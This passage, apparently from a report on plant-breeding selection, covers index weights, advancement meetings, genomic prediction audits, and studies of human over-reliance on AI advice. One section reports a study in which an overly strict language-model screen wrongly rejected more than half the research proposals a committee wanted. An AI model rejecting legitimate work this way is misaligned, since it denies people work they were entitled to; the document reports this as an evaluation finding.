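| Equal | 29% | 10% |
| 2.5 times | 93% | 128% |
| 5 times | 99% | 310% |

When one trait is five times as important as the other, the best threshold for the less important trait removes only one candidate in a hundred. Breeders are unlikely to guess that, and Batista and colleagues believe most breeders set their thresholds by intuition.

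Thresholds can also reject good lines when predictions are uncertain. If the breeder requires a line to be at least average for every trait, only line B of the three invented lines passes. Line C, which has outstanding Fusarium resistance, fails because its protein GEBV is −0.2. But if that GEBV has an accuracy of 0.5, there is about a 41% chance that the line's true protein merit is above average. A strict minimum makes more sense when the breeder has measured the trait well and a line below the minimum has no value, for instance because it can't be registered.

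Judging each line individually gives the breeder more freedom, for example to take account of a fault that nobody has scored. Breeding programmes have also made steady progress without formal indices, as Batista and colleagues concede. But the breeder may weigh traits differently from one line to the next without noticing. She might forgive low protein in a line from a favourite cross and reject another line for it an hour later. An index applies the same weights to every line, and colleagues can see and question them.

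A breeder who is unsure of the weights can calculate the index with several plausible sets of them. Line B comes first or second under all three sets in the table, so she can keep it without deciding how much weight to give protein. Lines A and C each move between first and third, so her knowledge of the market matters most for them.

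## Organising the decision so that people keep authority

People have to agree on the weights in an index, question the ranking it produces and sign the list of lines that advance. Larger programmes often do this at an annual advancement meeting. The participants' real authority depends largely on what they saw beforehand and how many lines they have time to discuss.

### An advancement meeting, step by step

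Kotch and Pazaran, in *Crop Advancement Meeting Guidelines*, wrote a model agenda for CGIAR's breeding programmes. It takes the form of a role play, with kumquats as the example crop, and has seven steps:

| Step | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of breeding | Opens the meeting and checks the actions agreed last time |
| 2 | Product manager | Sets out the target markets and the traits each one needs, and reviews how past varieties did |
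| 3 | Breeder | Nominates lines, starting with the most advanced |
| 4 | Decision team, chosen by the head of breeding | Advances, holds or rejects each nomination |
| 5 | Operations staff | Report on costs and speed |
| 6 | Product manager | Plans how to get the chosen lines to growers |
| 7 | Head of breeding | Sums up and assigns new actions |

The product manager presents the targets before the breeder names any lines, which makes it harder to adjust the targets to suit a favourite. The decision team applies a measure fixed in advance, and the breeder who nominates a line doesn't decide whether it goes forward. Excellence in Breeding's *Advancement meetings* (2019), a one-page summary of the process, gives final accountability to the head of breeding.

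The decision team receives the data two weeks ahead, which gives members enough time to form their own views. But if the data arrive as a ranked list, members also have two weeks to get used to the ranking.

CGIAR points out that formal gates between stages make it easier to document who made a decision and why. A useful record of a model-informed decision would include the GEBVs and index weights at the time, the trials behind them, and the reasons for the choice. Analysts refit models as new data come in, so an old ranking can be recovered only if someone saved it.

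Cassava breeders in Africa have gone furthest in writing down who decides what. *Development of portfolio management tools in crop breeding programs* (Egesi, Mbanjo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and five national programmes reduced 150 job titles to 27 roles, then listed which disciplines recommend, agree, give input, decide and carry out the decision at each stage. Before this, individual breeders decided alone. Under the new scheme, IITA recommends which clones enter national performance trials, and the national programmes decide. The decision team sees a standard template that compares each clone with current varieties and shows what farmers, processors and consumers thought of it.

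A programme could add its model to such a list, for instance by stating that the model's ranking is input and that a named person decides. But people may not use the decision rights that a chart gives them. Egesi and colleagues warn that natural scientists may still have more influence than social scientists, and they found only one product manager for the whole region. They collected the views of 64 workshop participants and did not test whether the scheme led to better choices.

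### Where the model comes in

The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) relies on genomic predictions most at the first selection decision. *Onerice breeding framework* (Bhosale, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard pipeline of 1,200 new lines. Each trial site grows about 200 of them, in partly overlapping sets, and a genomic model predicts breeding values (GEBVs) for all 1,200, including any that no site has grown. IRRI's breeders and their national partners then meet in the region and use the GEBVs to choose about 25 lines for the next stage and the parents of the next generation.

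At the second gate, the partners use the 25 lines' own trial results to decide which ones enter national trials. Lines near release then go into trials on at least 30 farms. To move into the seed supply, a line generally has to outyield both a recent benchmark and the farmers' current variety by more than 10%. Nominations for these farm trials are "blindfolded", which apparently means that the nominators don't know which programme bred each line.

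This division of labour is reasonable because field data are scarce at the first gate and plentiful by the last, but the first gate removes about 98% of the lines. Before the meeting, partners receive a report that typically contains every line's breeding value for each trait, index score and marker profile, but not field notes. Discussing all 1,200 lines would take 20 hours at one minute each, so members can probably debate only a few dozen near the cut.

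Many programmes now share the same analysis software. CGIAR's *Empowering breeding decisions with BIOFLOW* (2025) presents its Bioflow tool as giving analytics "a seat at the table" when breeders make decisions. Puech reports in *Bioflow gets smarter with new modules and cloud features* that 73 national breeding programmes use it regularly. In *Accelerated Breeding 2025 Goals*, Quinn (2025) lists Bioflow among the minimum standards for CGIAR's breeding teams and asks the teams to make advancement decisions jointly with partners. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a poor default setting could affect dozens of programmes at once.

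The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems mention automation bias. Its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit and policing but not plant or animal breeding, so breeding programmes appear free to choose their own safeguards.

### How many lines to keep

A good line rejected early is usually lost, while a poor line that stays in costs one more trial. Let p be the probability that a line is good, M the value the programme loses by rejecting a good line, and T the cost of testing a poor one. Keeping the line is the better choice when:

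p × M > (1 − p) × T, or p > T / (T + M)

In Brennan and Martin's figures, adding one line costs about $42 in the earlier trials and $740 in the later ones. If losing a good line costs $1,000 (an illustrative figure), the breeder should keep any line with more than a 4% chance of being good in the earlier trials and raise that threshold to 43% in the later ones.

A programme can also work out the price of each good line it rescues by keeping more of them. These are average results for the cohort of 400 lines with an accuracy of 0.5, where a good line is one of the true best 40:

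| Lines kept | Good lines among them | Extra trial cost compared with the row above | Cost per extra good line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.9 | – | – |
| 80 | 20.5 | $1,680 | $220 |
| 120 | 26.1 | $1,680 | $300 |
| 200 | 33.5 | $3,360 | $450 |

Testing 80 lines instead of 40 looks cheap at this stage, whereas 40 extra lines in the late trials would cost $29,600. The table slightly overstates the benefit of large trials, because the next trial will also miss some of the good lines that reach it. If the programme has a fixed number of plots, testing more lines also means fewer plots for each, which lowers accuracy.

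A study of research funding shows how a single accuracy figure can hide the more expensive error. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two automated screens on 959 proposals, of which a committee had passed 323 to peer review. One screen looked for keywords that experts had chosen, and the other used a language model:

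| | Keyword screen | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the committee's | 81% | 72% |
| Proposals wrongly rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Proposals wrongly passed | 115 | 96 |

The language model rejected more than half of the proposals the committee wanted. It also passed 19 fewer weak ones, so it would be the better screen if wrongly passing a proposal were more than 5.6 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In funding, wrongly rejecting a proposal is the worse error, because peer reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal that passes the screen but never see one that the screen rejects.

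The result is weak evidence about language models in general. Extra rules made this model strict, and it might have rejected fewer proposals with a different prompt. It was also judged against the committee's choices, and committees make mistakes. Breeders can still use the same method of counting. A team that tests a new ranking on old cohorts should count the good lines the ranking would have discarded separately from the poor lines it would have kept.

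### Judging before seeing the ranking

Safeguards against over-reliance don't always work. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, changing how people received advice improved their reliance on it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. A programme should therefore start with safeguards that cost little.

One of the easiest safeguards is to collect the breeder's scores in the field before anyone loads the GEBVs onto her tablet. If she has marked a line as poor and the model ranks it third, the team knows to look at that line again. Scoring first also protects her from anchoring on the model's rank.

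In the experiments described earlier, people who judged first were less easily misled, but doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall. One possible reason is that people hold on to a first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in that answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after allowing for who was right. The analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people, but it gives some reason to ask breeders to record how sure they are of their first score, so that they can treat a doubtful one as open to change.

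In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made the decision in several steps, usually answering before and after they saw the advice. Researchers rarely compare this with showing the advice first, so most reliance experiments can't establish which order works better.

A breeder doesn't have time to judge all 2,000 lines on a long list this way. The analyst could pick 100 lines, mostly from near the likely cut, and give them to the breeder in random order without their ranks. At two minutes per line, the breeder would need a little over three hours. The programme could send the decision team the field data in the first of the two weeks before the meeting and the GEBVs in the second. Members would mark each nominated line "advance", "hold" or "reject" before the GEBVs arrived.

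A short delay may help people who have already seen the advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who strongly trusted an AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. Delaying the advice for people with low trust, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help. Ten seconds on each of 200 lines adds up to 33 minutes, and a breeder might well not use that time to think about the decision.

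### What the report should show

A report that prints a range for each line makes it harder to treat the 40th line as better than the 41st. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw how confident an AI was followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to how reliable the model was. Both studies tested confidence in single answers, so neither shows how a team would choose 40 lines from a table of ranges.

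However, the ranges would overlap almost completely. In the cohort of 400, about 270 lines have a GEBV within one typical error of the 40th line's. The team still has to choose, and if the report shows only overlapping ranges, members might go back to choosing their favourites. A practical compromise is to sort the lines into three groups: those that go forward unless someone objects, those the meeting will discuss, and those that stay out unless someone nominates them. The report would list the lines in the middle group alphabetically or by family.

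Members can also score each criterion separately, such as disease, grain quality and fit with the market, before anyone speaks. A member who loves a line's appearance is then less likely to excuse its poor protein content without realising it, and the chair can see where opinions differ. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommended this approach for company decisions, drawing on research into job interviews. Five members who score 50 lines on four criteria produce 1,000 scores. That is a lot of work for lines that everyone would keep or drop anyway, so it makes more sense to score only the middle group this way.

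Breaking down the model's advice by data source is not a substitute for organising the decision so that people keep authority. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people use AI advice better when they can see what each source of data contributed. Overall, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed displays changed how often people accepted correct advice but made no detectable difference to how often they caught wrong advice.

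Before the meeting, a team can check what trade-offs it has been making. For rice at IRRI, Covarrubias-Pazaran, in *Bringing a selection index into the IRRI programs*, proposes working out the weights implied by past selections:

b = P⁻¹S

Here S lists how far the selected lines were above the average of all lines for each trait, and P is the covariance matrix of the traits. Suppose the traits are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations. If last year's selected lines were 0.8 above average for yield and 0.1 for protein, the team gave yield eight times the weight of protein. If the product manager says protein should count half as much as yield, members can settle the weights before they see which lines would benefit. *Bringing a selection index into the CIMMYT-Maize programs*, the same author's plan for maize, then compares the resulting index with the breeders' current practice.

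### Groups and an assigned critic

Eight people in a meeting don't provide eight independent checks if they have all read the same ranking. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2023) on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, groups followed an AI more than individuals did, whether the AI was right or wrong.

A large field trial with child protection teams in an American county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), had a better outcome. Teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and can visit only about 30% of the families. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. Teams used the score in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those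 in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The score summed up a family's past records, and notes from the teams' discussions suggest that this left them more time to consider what it didn't cover, such as recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have alone.

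The social workers had information of their own, as breeders do when they have walked the plots. In the reoffending experiment, the groups probably had little to add to what the AI already used. This may explain the different results, but neither study tested it. The child protection trial varied access to the score, not the use of teams, so it can't show that a team uses a score better than one person would. A breeding programme can still use the trial as a guide to running the meeting, where the group can spend little time on the GEBVs and ask each member what they know about a line that the model doesn't use.

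New suggestions from an AI can cause trouble if they arrive late. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave teams of three a product-design task. Some teams had a language model while gathering ideas and others had it while choosing among them, for 15 minutes in each case. Experts rated the early group's proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher. The late group did no better than teams without AI. They used 29% of their requests to get new ideas when they should have been improving old ones, and some of the AI's text reached the final submission without appearing in the team's chat.

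Something similar could happen if a breeder asks a language model for extra crosses during the meeting and adds two of them to the list. Nobody else would have compared them with the crosses already on it. Closing nominations a week before the meeting would prevent this with almost no effort. Later suggestions could wait for the next round.

Another safeguard is to give one member the job of arguing against the model. Under the CGIAR agenda, a decision team questions the breeder's nominations, but nobody is assigned to question the GEBVs that both sides rely on. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2024), a language model that argued against an AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people who received advice from several AIs at once relied on it more when the AIs agreed. A single dissenting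 AI eased the pressure to conform, but did not necessarily make people more accurate.

A critic who objects to everything will soon bore the others, so the job is more useful if it is narrow. The analyst could give the critic five highly ranked lines with few close relatives in the training population, and five from just below the cut. The critic would then spend perhaps half a day looking for reasons to replace any of the first five with lines from the second. If the role rotates each year, no one gets a reputation for being against the model.

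### Reserved places and written reasons

A programme can set aside some trial places for lines the model ranked low. Suppose it has 40 places for the 400 lines and fills four of them at random from the 360 lines below the cut. A line drawn this way has a 7.5% chance of belonging to the true best 40, compared with about 23% for each of the lines ranked 37th to 40th, which lose their places. The four places would then hold 0.3 good lines on average instead of 0.9, so the programme gives up about 0.6 of a good line in each cohort. In return, it gets some information about the good lines that the model ranks too low.

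The loss could disappear if the breeder fills the places with lines that impressed her in the field, but her choices would need to be about three times as likely to be good as random ones. That is plausible for disease resistance but less so for yield, which the cotton breeders found hard to judge by eye. The programme could give two of the four places to her choices and two to random lines, and label each line so that nobody later confuses them.

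If breeders have to explain only their overrides, accepting the model's choice becomes the easier option, as it was in the greenhouse gas experiment. It is fairer to ask for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or override the choice. A reason for accepting a line could be "two full sisters yielded well at three sites", which a colleague can check. "High GEBV" wouldn't count, because it only repeats the recommendation.

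Some evidence suggests that making people reflect helps. *First Impressions* cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. But people can write a good reason for a bad choice, and writing it down may make them more attached to that choice. At one minute each, writing reasons for 40 accepted lines takes 40 minutes. Doing the same for all 360 rejections would take six hours, so a random sample of 20 rejections is more realistic.

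### Paying people to check

All these safeguards depend on people's effort, which becomes harder to pay for as models improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research Knowledge at Wharton summarises, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. If a model is rarely wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will have almost the same record as one who checks carefully.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument. In the simplest case, a reviewer earns a fixed sum for each correct final answer, and the share of the model's errors she catches equals her effort. Each extra bit of effort costs her more than the last, and with a convenient choice of units she will choose:

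effort = pay per correct answer × the model's error rate

To get her to catch half the errors, the employer has to pay 5 units per correct answer if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 units if it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer.

This difficulty matters more at the bottom of a genomic ranking than near the top, where errors are far too common for it to arise. In the cohort of 400, the 200 lowest-ranked lines include only six or seven of the best 40, so a breeder who rejects all 200 unseen is right about 97% of the time. Rare mistakes in the data, such as two swapped seed packets, raise the same difficulty.

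Yin and colleagues propose planting test cases in which the employer knows that the AI's answer is wrong, and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her effort then depends on the size of the bonus and how common the test cases are, not on the model's accuracy. If test cases made up 5% of the work and the bonus were 10 units, she would again catch half the errors. The proof assumes that she responds only to money and can't tell a test case from ordinary work.

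Breeding programmes could build test cases from the model's past mistakes, one of the sources Yin and colleagues suggest. The analyst would add a few old lines that the model had misjudged to the list under new code numbers, with the early data and GEBVs available at the time, and remove them before the team made its final choice. This tests only desk decisions, because the breeder can't inspect a line that isn't in the field. It could also annoy her, so the programme should tell her in advance that the list contains some test lines.

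Besides money, what an evaluator can see can also affect whether people follow a recommendation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with help from an AI. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator would use their results to decide who got better-paid work. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched less often (26.2% of cases compared with 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%).

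The workers mostly feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. This fear was partly justified, because when Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their good track records made no difference.

A junior breeder at an advancement meeting might feel the same pressure, particularly if senior colleagues are proud of their ability to judge plants by eye. She could override the model a few times just to show that she has opinions. In a programme that has just spent heavily on genotyping, she might instead feel pressure to follow the model because that would be safer for her career. In either case, a chart of how often each breeder departs from the ranking would give breeders a reason to adjust their overrides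 to make the number look right. The programme can record overrides without displaying them by name, and judge breeders on how well their chosen lines perform.

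## Checking decisions against later results

Rejected lines leave the trials, so a programme can judge its breeders and its model only by the lines that somebody chose. As a result, a poor model can keep a good reputation for years.

Suppose two programmes each have 100 lines and advance the 20 that their models rank highest. In each programme, 10 of those 20 turn out to be good:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
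|---|---|---|
| Good lines among the 20 advanced | 10 | 10 |
| Good lines among the 80 rejected | 8 | 40 |
| Good lines expected if the programme grew 20 random rejects | 2 | 10 |

Suppose two breeding programmes each use a model to choose which lines to advance, and half of the advanced lines succeed in both. In programme A, only a tenth of the rejected lines would have succeeded, so the model is useful. In programme B, half of the rejected lines would have succeeded too, so choosing at random would have worked as well. Breeders in both programmes may conclude that their model works, because their records only cover the advanced lines. They would have to grow some of the rejected lines to check whether the model's picks are better.

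Correlating GEBVs with results among the advanced lines doesn't settle the question either, because those lines all have similar GEBVs. If a programme selects on GEBVs alone, the correlation among the selected lines is:

r(selected) = r × √(1 − q) / √(1 − r² × q)

Here r is the correlation in the whole cohort and q is the share of the variation in GEBVs that selection removes. Keeping the top tenth removes about 83%, so a correlation of 0.5 across 400 lines becomes about 0.23 among the top 40. With only 40 lines, the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.09 to 0.51. A breeder who finds a weak correlation among her advanced lines can't tell whether the model is useless or the lines' GEBVs are too similar.

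### What the next model learns from

The programme then retrains its model on the results it has. *The effect of selection on allele frequencies and diversity in wheat* reports how many lines reached each stage of an Ohio State University programme that advances lines by genomic selection. The 2018 cohort began with 786 lines in single plots at one location. Of these, 240 went on to a second stage, 56 to a third and eight to the last, which had six locations. At the international wheat centre CIMMYT, about 4,500 lines a year enter the first yield trials and about 1,000 go on to the second stage. *Improving wheat grain yield genomic prediction accuracy using historical data* used ten seasons of results from the second stage only, so its data left out more than three-quarters of the lines the centre had tested for yield.

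Retraining corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the model overrates a family, breeders grow its lines and see them do badly, and retraining lowers their GEBVs. But breeders reject lines from a family the model underrates, so they collect little data that could raise those lines' GEBVs later. *Restructuring breeding programs 2*, a livestock study, similarly warns that predictions for candidates from other families may become less accurate if breeders measure only the offspring of top animals.

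Livestock geneticists have studied the problem of missing results, which they call preselection bias, for longer than crop breeders. Patry and Ducrocq examined dairy evaluations after breeders had culled most young bulls based on their genomic predictions. A pedigree-based evaluation treats bulls as average sons of their parents, but the surviving bulls are better than average. Evaluations that ignored the culling underestimated the survivors by 0.15 to 0.34 genetic standard deviations. Stricter culling increased the bias. For a trait with a heritability of 0.36, it rose from 0.15 when breeders kept a quarter of the bulls to 0.23 when they kept a tenth. Adding stand-in records for every candidate, based on the genomic predictions, reduced the bias to 0.03 or less.

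The missing animals therefore made the programme underrate its own selections, which might lead breeders to keep using older bulls. Newer methods may avoid this bias. *Investigating the impact of preselection on subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluation* (Jibrila, ten Napel and colleagues, 2020) simulated an evaluation that analyses pedigrees, markers and measurements together. According to *Inference about quantitative traits under selection*, the study found no bias even after leaving out all information on the culled animals. But an unbiased evaluation can still lose accuracy, because culled animals have no offspring and lack some or all of the measurements, as *Impact of genomic preselection on subsequent genetic evaluations with ssGBLUP* points out for pigs.

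Keeping poor lines in the training population can make it more informative because a model learns which markers matter by comparing good lines with bad ones. Michel and colleagues tested this on Austrian wheat by training one model on randomly chosen lines and another on the highest- and lowest-performing lines from each year. For yield, 150 lines from the two extremes gave a correlation of 0.38, about the same as 300 random lines (0.37). The advantage nearly disappeared when they compared the extremes with the full set of about 700 lines. Even their lowest-performing lines had reached multi-location trials, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the lines that breeders rejected earlier would have added.

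Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, give a reason not to spend much on testing poor lines just to train the model. They simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding. In each cycle, the programme tested 150 of 1,000 candidates and added the results to the training population. In the early cycles, accuracy was slightly higher if the 150 were the top-ranked candidates, or half from the top and half from the bottom, than if they were random. Testing only the bottom 150 was slightly worse. By the tenth cycle, the choice of candidates made almost no difference. Never updating the model was far worse, with genetic gain levelling off at around the eighth cycle.

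Adding the top-ranked candidates to the training data worked well because most of them became parents of the next generation, so the data included close relatives of the lines the model had to predict next. Breeders want trial results for the top-ranked candidates anyway. Neyhart and colleagues mention unpublished results from a real barley programme in which adding only the selected lines improved accuracy more than adding random ones.

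In the simulation, though, genes acted independently and their effects added up, as the prediction model assumed. Real traits fit these assumptions less well. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports that accuracy in real birds was lower than in simulations for most traits. A simulation built on the model's assumptions also can't reveal an entire family that the model misjudges. Breeders can reasonably train the model mostly on their best lines, but they need some rejected lines to check whether it is right.

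### Setting up an audit

An audit begins before sowing, when the analyst saves every candidate's GEBVs, the index weights and the model version, and nobody changes them afterwards. The breeder saves her own list, made before she sees the ranking. If the analyst refits the model with the harvest data, comparing it with that same harvest doesn't show how well it predicts new results.

Suppose the cohort has 400 lines and 40 trial places. The model and the breeder each list 40 lines, and 12 lines are on both lists. The programme would grow all 68 listed lines, plus a random 48 of the other 332. If the final 40 all come from the two lists, the audit adds 76 lines to the trial. At Brennan and Martin's early-trial cost of $42 a line, that is about $3,200. Reserving four places each year for random low-ranked lines would be cheaper, but collecting 48 results would take 12 years.

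All the lines should be grown in the same trials under code numbers, so that field staff don't know who chose them. Michel and colleagues did much of this in their 2014 wheat trial.

After harvest, the analyst compares predicted with observed merit using their correlation, the average error and the regression slope. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose it predicts that four lines will yield +0.4, +0.2, 0 and −0.2 tonnes per hectare relative to an established variety, and they actually yield +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The correlation is perfect, and the model ranked the lines correctly. But its predictions were 0.15 too high on average, and the slope of 0.5 means that the lines differed by only half as much as predicted. *Prioritization of SNP markers for genomic prediction in closed beef cattle populations* similarly combines the correlation and slope with the mean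 squared error, which measures the size of the errors regardless of their direction.

Each of the 48 randomly sampled lines represents about seven unlisted lines, so the analyst should count it about seven times in any estimate for the whole cohort.

Each trait needs its own check. *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* compared predictions with field results over three cycles of selection. Accuracy was between −0.05 and 0.37 for early plant height, and between 0.43 and 0.61 for two other traits. The lines a model would select are also worth checking. *Improving hybrid breeding efficiency in winter oilseed rape under sparse multi-environment testing* used 61 sets of trials and found only a moderate correlation between a model's accuracy and how consistently it selected the same hybrids when some of the data were missing.

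### Scoring the model, the breeder and the overrides

The comparison between the model and the breeder depends on the 28 lines that only the model chose and the 28 that only the breeder chose, because the 12 lines on both lists count equally for each. The random lines show whether either list was better than the lines both left out.

Overrides need a separate score, because the breeder makes them after seeing the GEBVs. For each one, the programme records the line she added, the line she removed, the difference in their GEBVs (d), the advantage she expected from the added line (h) and her reason. It then has to grow both lines. The fraction of her claimed advantage that proved real, k in the earlier formula for swaps, is:

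k = (average yield advantage of the added lines + average d) / average h

Suppose she makes 20 swaps with an average d of 0.12 tonnes per hectare and an average h of 0.4. If the added lines yield 0.06 tonnes per hectare more than the removed ones, k is (0.06 + 0.12) / 0.4, or 0.45. This assumes the GEBVs aren't inflated. If her reason was rust resistance, the programme should compare the lines' rust scores as well.

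Small differences take a long time to detect. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the difference = 2s²/N + u²/Y

Here s is the standard deviation of the lines' trial averages, N is the total number of lines in each group and Y is the number of seasons. The difference between the groups also varies from season to season, with standard deviation u, because one year's weather can favour the families in one group. More lines reduce only the first part. With illustrative values of 0.5 tonnes per hectare for s and 0.1 for u, and new lines every season, a programme would need roughly these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

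| True difference (t/ha) | Seasons | Lines in each group, each season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 55 |

In the cohort of 400 lines, where the model's accuracy is 0.5, its top 40 lines yield about 0.39 tonnes per hectare more than the rest. One or two seasons should therefore be enough to tell whether such a model is better than chance. Detecting a difference of 0.2 tonnes per hectare between the model's choices and the breeder's would take about six years with 28 lines in each group, and few programmes will ever detect a difference of only 0.1.

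Override records are even noisier. With 20 swaps like those in the example, the 95% margin of error on k is about ±0.8, so the estimate of 0.45 is almost uninformative. With 300 swaps, the margin is about ±0.2. Programmes would have to pool several years of overrides, probably from several breeders, and even then could distinguish only the most common reasons for overriding. Ranking individual breeders on one season's overrides would be unfair.

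### The seed sorters

An audit can show that a model has become less reliable, but someone has to work out why. At one plant breeding company, seed sorters worked this out after a model had taken over their work. Tomislav Karačić, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, describes the case in the school's *Does increased use of AI have to mean job losses?* (2025).

The company had decided not to use gene editing and invested in machine learning to keep up with competitors that used it. It also used machine learning to sort seed for sale. By industry standards, at least 90% of the seeds in a packet must germinate, and a batch at 85% loses nearly all its value. Sorters used machines but also judged seeds by looking at, rubbing and smelling them, and found it hard to explain how they recognized bad ones.

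The company then built machines that took an X-ray image of each seed. A model predicted whether the seed was good, and air tubes sent the seed to the right bag. The model was very accurate at first. The sorters became machine operators, who pressed start and stop and cleaned the equipment. But after decades of handling seeds, the X-rays let them see inside the seeds for the first time. They began to notice patterns, which they discussed only among themselves.

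Later, the machines became less reliable, and the developers didn't know why. The sorters had already noticed unfamiliar patterns in the images. With their help, the company worked out that its new varieties had new defects. These were visible in the X-rays, but the model couldn't identify them because they hadn't existed when the developers trained it.

On the developers' advice, the company gave the sorters a new job checking the quality of the machines' work. The sorters later started research projects with laboratory technicians and seed researchers. The change took about five years. Karačić thinks it could easily have gone worse. If the company had replaced the sorters too early, it might have been unable to operate, and if the sorters hadn't paid attention in their new jobs, they might have missed the patterns.

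This account draws on a chapter of Karačić's doctoral thesis, *Reframing AI* (2025), based on detailed observation at the facility. Karačić and two of his supervisors, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman, presented what appears to be the same case in 2023 as *From Menial Workers to Knowledge Producers*. The sorters kept their old skills, and *Reframing AI* emphasises that new imaging equipment also let them learn things they couldn't have learned by hand.

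The case shows that people who keep looking at the material can recognise a change that a fixed model can't. It doesn't show how often they would, because LSE gives no error rates and there was no similar company without experienced sorters for comparison. The sorters had learned their trade before the machines arrived. Someone hired later to press start and stop would see the same X-rays but wouldn't have decades of experience handling and sorting seeds, so the arrangement may stop working once the sorters retire.

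A seed company can test germination within days or weeks, so it learns that a model is failing much sooner than a breeder does. A breeder can still copy the most useful part of the arrangement by having experienced people regularly look at the raw images and plots, including those of rejected lines.

### Whether long use weakens judgement

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy. The drop in tumour detection mentioned earlier appears to come from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews. After several clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

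The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The review also cites a randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues in which the same kind of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would come to depend on it. The review considers the evidence from aviation stronger. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If breeders are similar, a breeder who relies on GEBVs for years might still score rust accurately but be slower to ask why a whole family is doing worse than predicted.

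Experiments on other tasks give some support for this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost less, and those who had asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not have caused the difference. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged information with an AI's help. They did better with the help but didn't learn to judge well alone. Over the four weeks, the share of their messages that simply agreed with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%.

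None of these studies followed breeders, and the seed sorters became more skilled. A model's effect on skill probably depends on what work it leaves people to do. The sorters had to interpret new images and later solve other people's problems, while a breeder who only approves a list gets little practice.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain how to measure such changes. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. Their method compares people with different histories on the same task. These invented results are for breeders choosing the better of two lines:

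| Used GEBVs in earlier rounds | Sees GEBVs now | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 60% |
| Never | Yes | 70% |
| Always | Yes | 66% |
| Always | No | 55% |

The immediate effect of seeing GEBVs is +10 percentage points. The habituation effect, the change that comes from long use, is 66 − 70, or −4. The two effects add up to a gain of 6 points, and a trial that measured only this gain would miss the decline. The skilling effect, the difference between the two groups without GEBVs, is 55 − 60, or −5. It is negative when people have lost skill and positive when they have learned from the model.

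Wang and Baiocchi would estimate all of these by randomly assigning some people to have the advice throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. A trial with five rounds needs at least ten people to cover every pattern, and many more for a clear answer. Few breeding programmes employ that many breeders, so several would have to work together. The method also assumes that the model stays the same during the trial, but breeding programmes usually retrain theirs. They could avoid this problem by using old lines with known results and one saved set of GEBVs.

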